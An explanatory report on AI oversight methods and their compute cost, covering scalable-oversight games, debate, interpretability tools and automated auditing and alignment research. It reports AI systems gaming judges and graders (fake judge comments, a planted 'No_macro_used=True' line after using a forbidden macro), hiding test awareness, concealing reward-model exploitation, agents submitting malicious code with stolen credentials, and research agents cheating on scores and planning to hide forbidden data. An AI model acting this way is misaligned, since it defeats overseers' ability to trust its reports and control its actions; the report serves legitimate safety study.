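- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among the players.
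- In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a malicious function in a program, and the overseer inspects the code.
- In Wargames, the opponent plays an AI trying to escape from a company, and the overseer plays its monitor.

Each model received two scores per game, one as overseer (E_G) and one as opponent (E_H). These are Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players, and they predict that the overseer wins with probability

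p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer wins half the time against an opponent with the same score, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues then plotted these scores against general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They expected a flat line for models too weak to play the game, a rising line once extra ability starts to help, and another flat line once they master it. The slopes matter most, because oversight gets easier as both sides improve if the overseer's line is steeper than the opponent's, and harder if it is less steep.

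A developer could use a chain of models to oversee one far stronger than any trusted model. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The chain succeeds only if every step does. Suppose an overseer beats an opponent of equal general ability 91% of the time, and both lines have a slope of 1. Across a gap of 400 points, one step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. If the overseer instead beats an equal opponent only half the time, one step across the same gap succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps together succeed 6% of the time. Chains therefore help only when the overseer has an advantage over an opponent of equal ability.

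The table shows the estimated success at a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Success at a 400-point gap | Overseer's score as ability rises | Opponent's score as ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Rises | Flat |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Rises faster than the opponent's | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Rises | Mostly flat |

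Debate's success rate is only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. Random players almost never win the other games, so debate's much higher success rate doesn't show that it works better. As the capability gap widens, the chance of success generally falls in every game. For debate it falls toward 50%, where the judge provides essentially no oversight.

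These figures are also extrapolations. Only 274 points separated the strongest and weakest models in the study, and the debate results come from 20 questions in each of four datasets. On one of those datasets, stronger judges did hardly any better than weaker ones. The opponents were told to deceive, so they may not behave like models that learned to deceive in training.

### Judges who already have an opinion

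A real judge usually has some idea of the answer before the debate starts. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) studied people who knew that the AI system they were evaluating was usually but not always right. In one experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-4. Half first read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both possible answers. Reading these arguments didn't improve accuracy overall, but it did help when GPT-4's own answer was wrong.

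In the second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims gave no overall benefit. Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier study in which people assisted by a language model had outperformed both the model alone and unassisted people. Much of that success may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This strategy stops working once the model knows everything the person does.

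Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the subject. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of at most 100 words.

| Method with human judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
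|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% (not significant) |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% (not significant) |
| Debate, several judges with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate corrected some false beliefs, but a single judge still chose the wrong answer 42% of the time on questions with only two options. The people in the consultancy group also started out more accurate and had less room to improve, which makes the two methods harder to compare.

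Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but seemed to lower that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. When copies of the same model discussed the question, judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models. A developer that replaces human judges with several copies of one model may therefore gain little from the extra compute.

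### Training models through debate

Debate was meant to be a training method, but most experiments have used it only to evaluate answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge never saw the right answers. In ordinary training, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. In debate training, the same model also wrote a critique before the vote. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, for example, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

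With the judge alone, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments to its solution that were made to look like the judge's. Midway through training, it did this in nearly every answer. The judge's analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge-only peak and that result.

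The stability is more useful than the extra 2 points. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it needs a method that doesn't get worse if training runs too long.

Debate training also took more compute because it needed more steps to reach peak accuracy. Only about half of each batch trained the solver, and the learning rate had to be four times lower to keep training stable. Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost all problems, because the judge was biased toward long answers. They think debate training will usually lead the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them, even though a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

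When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it voted, it was easier to fool, and the critic made up quotations and bluffed. Letting the solver reply to the critique raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. More debate can therefore partly make up for a weaker judge, but it uses more compute per training example.

Arcadia Alignment found a similar pattern without training, using best-of-N to choose the answers most likely to win. On programming problems, choosing answers by the judge's score alone made them less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. A rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and logic puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. On the proofs, giving the solver more thinking tokens also worked better than debate. The study covered just 28 questions, so it is better evidence that the benefit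 varies between tasks than of the benefit's size.

### Does debate get better automatically?

In theory, debate gets better automatically as models improve, because both debaters are copies of the model and any improvement also gives the judge a better critic. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) says this depends on models getting better at refuting arguments as they get better at arguing in general. That may not happen. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models became better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticize.

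Engels and colleagues' results support a weaker claim. Debaters' scores stayed flat as their general ability rose, so judges were about as accurate with strong debaters as with weak ones. That is better than in Backdoor Code, where stronger opponents won more often, but accuracy rose only when the judge improved.

Experiments on training without a critic also suggest that the judge's quality is decisive. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics against fixed judges of different sizes from the same family. Late in training, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted 99% of wrong answers, the 3-billion one 86% and the 7-billion one 47%. The model's accuracy hardly improved with any of them. In two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger advantage in ability over the model was fooled sooner, so a large advantage wasn't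 enough to protect the judge. The models were tiny, and almost all the judges were at least as large as the model in training, so the results provide little evidence about judges much weaker than the models they supervise.

Debate can therefore improve with each generation of models if the developer also replaces the judge. The new judge could be an AI model from the previous generation, but the developer would then have to trust every judge in the chain. A human judge doesn't improve when the model does. The improvement has also required extra safety effort so far, since Kenton and colleagues had to adjust the word limits and learning rate to keep the critic from taking over.

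In another experiment, they trained only the critic, using the right answers. When they rewarded it for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change. A stronger critic may therefore identify the right answer and still fail to persuade the judge.

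## Interpretability tools that explain a model's internals

Debate and reasoning monitors depend on what a model writes, and a model can leave out its real reasons. Interpretability researchers look for those reasons in the model's activations and parameters. Unlike a probe, which tests for one thing chosen in advance, the tools in this section are meant to show what a model is representing without anyone first deciding what to look for.

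Developers need compute to build these tools and more each time they use them. As with probes, each new base model needs its own tool. Fine-tuned versions of the same model take less compute, because developers can adapt the base model's tool instead of building a new one. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Gemma Scope 2* for the chat versions of Google's base models.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

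The numbers in a model's activations are hard to read one at a time, because each may reflect several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a list of d activations, x, as a much longer list of M features, f, almost all of which are zero. It then rebuilds the activations from the features:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets weak features to zero. Training adjusts the two tables of weights, W_enc and W_dec, and the constants b_enc and b_dec to minimize

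‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features that aren't zero)

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. No one specifies in advance which features the SAE should learn. After training, a person or a language model looks at the passages where a feature is active and guesses what it represents. For example, one feature in Google's Gemma 2 model is active on idioms such as "knock their socks off".

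### What drives the cost

An SAE with M features and activations of width d has about 2Md parameters, so by the 6ND rule, training it on T tokens takes about 12MdT operations. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained many SAEs with 131,000 features on 8 billion tokens each. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, whose activations are 3,584 wide, training each of these SAEs takes about 4.5 × 10^19 operations, or roughly 0.01% of the model's own training compute.

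The total was far larger because the team wanted to cover the whole model. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and the team trained SAEs at three locations in each. Training one SAE of this size at each of the 126 locations would take a little over 1% of the model's training compute. But the team trained several versions at each location with different degrees of sparsity, some with up to a million features. It also covered a 2-billion-parameter model and parts of a 27-billion-parameter one, and trained more than 2,000 SAEs in all. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) puts the total at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B and over 20% of that used to train GPT-3.

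Storage was another large expense. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to avoid running the 9B model again for every SAE. Running the model over 8 billion tokens takes about three times as many operations as training one of these SAEs on the resulting activations. Storing the activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as generating them again.

The successor covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. It required storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the original, and training more than a trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind (2025). It also includes tools that follow a feature across layers, which separate SAEs can't do. In a simple implementation, the compute for these tools grows with the square of the number of layers, since every layer connects to every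 later one. McDougall and colleagues made the compute grow roughly linearly by skipping inactive features, but the number of parameters still grows with the square. They trained the all-layer version only for the two smallest models.

Whether full coverage takes a growing share of compute depends on how many features a larger model needs. If the number of features grows in proportion to the model's width, the total size of the SAEs grows in proportion to the model, and the share stays level or falls. But the number of features may have to grow faster than that. The OpenAI study *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error, and that adding features reduced the error more slowly in larger models. Larger SAEs also need more data. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training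 grew as the 0.65 power of the number of features, so ten times as many features would take about 4.5 times the tokens and 45 times the compute.

Computing all 131,000 features of an SAE at one location in Gemma 2 9B takes about 5% as many operations as the model needs to process the token. Doing so at all 126 locations would take more than six times as many operations as the model itself. A developer who wants to track only one known feature can compute just that feature, which takes about as much compute as a linear probe.

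### What more features bought

OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. In larger SAEs, many features tend to stop activating during training, which wastes compute. Only 12 million of the 34 million features in an earlier SAE still activated after training. OpenAI made changes to reduce this problem, and only 7% of its SAE's features stopped activating.

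Sparse autoencoders with more features were generally better on every measure tested. They reconstructed activations more accurately and more often contained a feature for a known concept. Their features were also easier to explain, and each one affected fewer of the model's predictions.

Even the largest SAE missed a lot. When the team replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This figure measures the SAE's quality, not the compute needed to train it. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares using the SAE's reconstruction with deleting the activations. But deleting a whole layer's activations does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

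The goal of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is to help people understand a model, and better reconstruction doesn't guarantee that. An SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each one its own feature, but nobody would learn anything from it.

Results on practical tasks were disappointing. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported that classifiers built on SAE features were worse than ordinary linear probes at recognizing harmful requests that differed from the training examples, and the team made SAEs a lower priority. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) describes a more basic problem. SAEs and several other tools can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social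 emotion in a dead salmon. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence unless the same method fails to produce one for a random network.

### Explaining activations in sentences

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation in a few sentences instead of a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds an NLA from two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from and tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

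Both copies first train on summaries written by another Claude model. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, while the reconstructor learns to use them. The basic reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. Some early runs that skipped the initial training on summaries ended in garbled text, although reconstruction was improving.

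Both networks in an NLA are copies of the target model, so building an NLA takes more compute for a larger model. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Even at full theoretical speed, the chips would have used less than 0.1% of the compute Google used to train the model on 14 trillion tokens. But the NLA covers only one layer, and the choice of layer matters. In one experiment, an NLA in the middle of a model revealed why the model behaved strangely, but an NLA two-thirds of the way through did not.

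Most of the compute goes to using the NLA. It writes about 500 tokens to explain one activation, and the verbalizer is as large as the target, so explaining every token takes about 500 times as much compute as the target used to process them. This ratio doesn't fall as models grow. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and infeasible to explain every token of a large training run. Sampling makes the amount of compute manageable. If the NLA explains 50 activations per transcript, it writes about 25,000 tokens however long the transcript is, but it can miss a thought that was present at only a few of the transcript's tokens.

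Longer training made the explanations more informative. As reconstruction improved, NLAs for three Claude models scored higher on five tasks that tested for information the activation should contain. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on one task for Claude Opus 4.6. Reconstruction improved only with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times more compute than the one before.

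The explanations also contain many false details, and further training barely changed how often these appeared. Given a passage about Korean royal records, for example, an NLA might name a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred across several neighboring tokens.

### What the audits found

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to check how often the model suspected it was being tested without saying so. A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would elsewhere. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the team found signs of suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned its suspicion. The same method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both about designing evaluations.

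A model's beliefs can't be checked directly, so the team tested whether the rate at which NLAs detected suspicion of being tested changed when it should. Rewriting the test questions to sound more realistic tended to lower the rate, and pushing the model's activations toward or away from "this is a test" raised or lowered it. These checks support using NLAs to compare tests with one another, but not to measure the strength of the model's suspicion. On a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the NLAs detected suspicion less often than Claude's output stated it, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the relevant sentences.

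Another audit examined a case in which Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The NLA's explanations described the line as a way to mislead the task's grader, but the model's written output never mentioned this. Such evidence becomes more useful as models write down less of their reasoning.

The most demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting these biases. According to the technology site Noqta, agents with NLAs succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, and the comparison agents less than 3%. That is a large relative improvement,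 but the agents with NLAs still missed the problem at least 85% of the time, so a model can't be cleared for release just because they find nothing wrong.

SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of this test. They had features for individual biases, such as the one involving chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them. NLAs could find that idea even though their own training data didn't include the invented documents, probably because the NLA began as a copy of the misaligned model and so already contained the knowledge. But when agents could search the pretraining data, which included the documents, a simple text search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

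### Reading neurons directly

If the model's own neurons were understandable, developers wouldn't need to train an SAE. A neuron is one unit in the middle of a layer's feed-forward block, the part that processes each token separately. It computes a single number, multiplies a fixed list of weights by it, and adds the result to the layer's output. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In a 2023 OpenAI project, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable even by the most generous measure.

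*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), by Nick Cammarata, argues that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata, who started the 2023 project and now works at Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. On this account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated ideas started with one idea and extended to others connected to it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

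Anthropic has similar evidence, but it supports a narrower claim. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron that adds only one concept at a time could still do different jobs in different contexts, so the result doesn't confirm the 90% figure.

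*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that a model's computation can be described with as few active neurons as active SAE features, which removes one of the main reasons for training SAEs. In open models, steering behavior with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors added by fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study methods meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

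This approach avoids the compute needed to train SAEs and the storage needed for activations, but someone still has to work out what each neuron does and which ones matter for a given token. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

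inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, used the same limit of 2.9% to compare models of different sizes. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. The number they needed still rose:

| Model family | Sizes | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
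| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Reading neurons one by one scales well only if a program does it. A person would have to do about 20 times as much work per token for the largest Gemma model as for the smallest. If a program spends a fixed amount of compute on each neuron, its overhead shrinks relative to the model's own compute, because in every model family the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the model's compute per token.

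### Do better models make better interpreters?

Machines already have to do most of the feature labeling. Gemma Scope contains more than 30 million features, and a person spending one minute on each would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years, to label them. A language model the size of Gemma 2 9B could process 10,000 tokens for each feature using a little over 1% of the compute it took to train. Labeling the neurons of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would take much less work, since it has only about 1.3 million.

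There is some evidence that better interpreting models do this work better. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Using only a description, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with activity predicted from the description, they reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. Better interpreters probably contributed to the increase from 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023 to 90% of neuron halves in 2026, but the models under study and the definition of "interpretable" also changed.

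There is a more direct reason to expect automatic improvement from NLAs than from the other tools, because the interpreter starts as a copy of the model it explains. The NLA for Opus 4.6 did better than those for two smaller Claude models on four of the five tests, though it rebuilt activations less accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against attributing this to scale, since the three NLAs had different training budgets.

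The main argument against relying on this trend is that better models also write more convincing explanations, even when the explanations are wrong. Tests can miss these errors. The OpenAI team describes a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score. Such an explanation would also do well at picking out the right passages from random text, which rarely contains the word, so the 95% is weaker evidence than it seems. Checking how often an explanation wrongly predicts activity takes much more compute, and the OpenAI team found it too expensive to do with GPT-4.

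Interventions are a better test, because an explanation has to predict what the model will do. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Anthropic's researchers changed the rabbit in the NLA's explanation to a mouse, converted the edited text back into an activation, and used the difference to alter the model. Claude stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The intervention worked only about half the time, so the explanation captured only part of the plan.

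A stronger interpreter may also infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. This is a risk with a verbalizer because it is a full language model. An SAE or a linear probe does simple arithmetic on the activations, which leaves little room for this error. A verbalizer's explanation may also omit some information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger, even where simpler tools can detect it, and they don't know whether an NLA would find it.

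## Replacing researchers' time with compute

Most of the methods described so far still need skilled people. For example, people spent 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's final classifier system, and researchers still have to think of new training methods and check that they work. This part of the alignment tax doesn't fall when chips get cheaper. AI agents can now do some of this work, which replaces people's hours with compute. They can audit other models by examining what those models did, and do alignment research by looking for better ways to train models.

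### Auditing more text than people can read

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives an idea of what an automated audit costs. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work to examine, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the reading, which used roughly $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models) that OpenAI provided for free.

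People would have needed far more time and money to read the transcripts. Even if the average transcript had only a million tokens, reading them all at 250 words per minute would take 65,000 hours, or about 32 working years, and cost nearly $10 million at $150 per hour. METR says a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available.

OpenAI's own review was larger. According to Fortune (2026), the company used AI agents to scan more than 7 billion logs, and the compute cost an estimated $4 million to $15 million, depending on which chips the company used.

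METR's researchers had serious doubts about their AI analysts. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check, and made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data from a figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, the analyst didn't clearly describe this as deceptive. METR couldn't rule out that the analysts were being deliberately deceptive, since they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR believes a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

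In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured this kind of reliability on transcripts that people had already labeled. When auditors could wrongly flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Catching more cases meant more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but not yet suitable where a company needs to catch nearly every case.

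False alarms can use up the skilled researchers' time that an automated auditor is meant to save. Suppose a company audits a million transcripts, of which 1,000 contain sandbagging. With a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, the auditor finds 800 of them but also flags about 50,000 transcripts that contain none. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flagged transcript, the review takes about 8,500 hours.

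### The first automated alignment researchers

Research agents have to come up with ideas as well as read. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a developer has to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. This resembles the problem people will face if they have to supervise models that know more than they do. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

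PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak model's help, and C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If W is 60%, S is 75% and C is 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, including the compute for training models. At $150 per hour and eight hours a day, the researchers' time would cost $16,800, so the agents achieved a much better result for about the same money.

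The agents' methods didn't always work in new settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, while the second-best helped on mathematics but made programming worse. A test on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems found no significant improvement. According to Anthropic's article, this test used the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it used one that had scored only 0.78, so the best method may still work at that scale.

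The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some worked out the correct test labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On programming problems, some ran the code to see whether it worked instead of using the weak model's labels. Anthropic disqualified the results in which it detected cheating.

### One research loop

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended this approach to ten problems, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking and reward hacking. For each problem, a team of agents tried to fix a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters:

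1. Four agents read the literature and write a shared survey of methods.
2. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and one another's results. Each chooses a method to try.
3. Each agent writes a short paper describing its method before it sees any results. A monitor checks the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip.
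5. A separate program tests the trained model and returns its scores.
6. The agent posts the results for the others and starts again.

The loop runs until the scores stop improving, up to a limit of 48 hours. Each agent costs about $4 an hour in API use, so five agents cost at most $960 per problem. That is less than the $1,200 one researcher would cost for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour. Training also takes about 75 chip-hours for a typical 150 methods, and testing takes more.

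The agents had to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The total score is the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven progress. For example, a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third gets a total score of 32%, while the ordinary average would be 55%.

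### Results on ten alignment failures

According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the safety gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains remained when Chen and colleagues applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

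The comparison favors the agents because the people couldn't revise the plan they submitted after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85%, an average over the best methods from several runs, with the human proposals' 20%, an average that includes the weaker ideas. Anthropic also reports a fairer comparison, in which the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human one.

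The methods also reduced performance. Anthropic's summary says they didn't degrade capabilities, but scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten selected methods, and fell by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the methods passed the capability check. But if scores were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times.

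A more ambitious experiment tested whether a model could align a somewhat stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The result is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet had optimized directly for the audit used to measure it, so the method may do less well on other tests.

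### When a better score means a safer model

Chen and colleagues checked their methods with Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations to provoke bad behavior and a judge model scores the result from 1 (safe) to 10. For two problems, they audited methods from different places in the ranking:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
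| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking gave almost as much improvement as those at the top. If this holds more widely, a developer gains little safety by paying for a longer search against the same benchmarks. Two problems are too few to be sure, and the small models may already have been near the limit of what training could fix.

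The choice of benchmarks mattered much more. When a team optimized for a single prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third. Improvements also barely transferred in a similar experiment with jailbreaks. People had selected and checked the benchmarks in the main study, so the agents' success still depended on skilled human work.

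Some of these agents cheated too. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, the agent retested the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Some agents planned to disguise forbidden training data so that the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents and relied partly on their written reasoning, and newer models may reveal less of their reasoning.

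### Errors that no benchmark catches

Many important questions in alignment have no benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of the research agents is trying to deceive anyone. Developers can't safely test whether a powerful AI would cause a catastrophe if it had the chance. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and probes, and nobody has a reliable way to check their judgments of how much that evidence proves.

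Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

Agents that share the same parameters and training data may also share the same blind spots. Suppose five agents each test a dangerous model, and each has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 times, but if they share one blind spot that causes all their misses, all five will miss it once in five times. Paying for more agents may therefore add little useful evidence if they make the same errors.

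Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge research that has no clear score. Bowkis and colleagues see weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight as the leading options, but think both have unsolved problems. Debate, for example, has no good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are related.

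### Why a large tax may be affordable

Automated researchers don't have to compete for customers, so Leike argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that they can bear a much higher performance tax than a commercial product. If alignment work would take a share w of a new model's development cost without the tax, and the tax is T, the work costs

w × (1 + T)

If w is 1% and the tax is 1,000% (T = 10), this is 1% × 11 = 11%. The aligned researcher then needs eleven times as much compute as an unaligned one, but the total cost of development rises by only 10%.

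The result depends on alignment work starting as a small share, w, of the model's development cost. If w were 10%, the same tax would raise the cost of alignment work to 110% of the original development cost.

The performance tax also has to stay fairly stable from one generation to the next. Each aligned model does the research for its successor, so a growing tax makes every later round more expensive. If the research takes an 11% share for one generation and that share doubles with each generation, it reaches 88% after three more generations and 176% after four.

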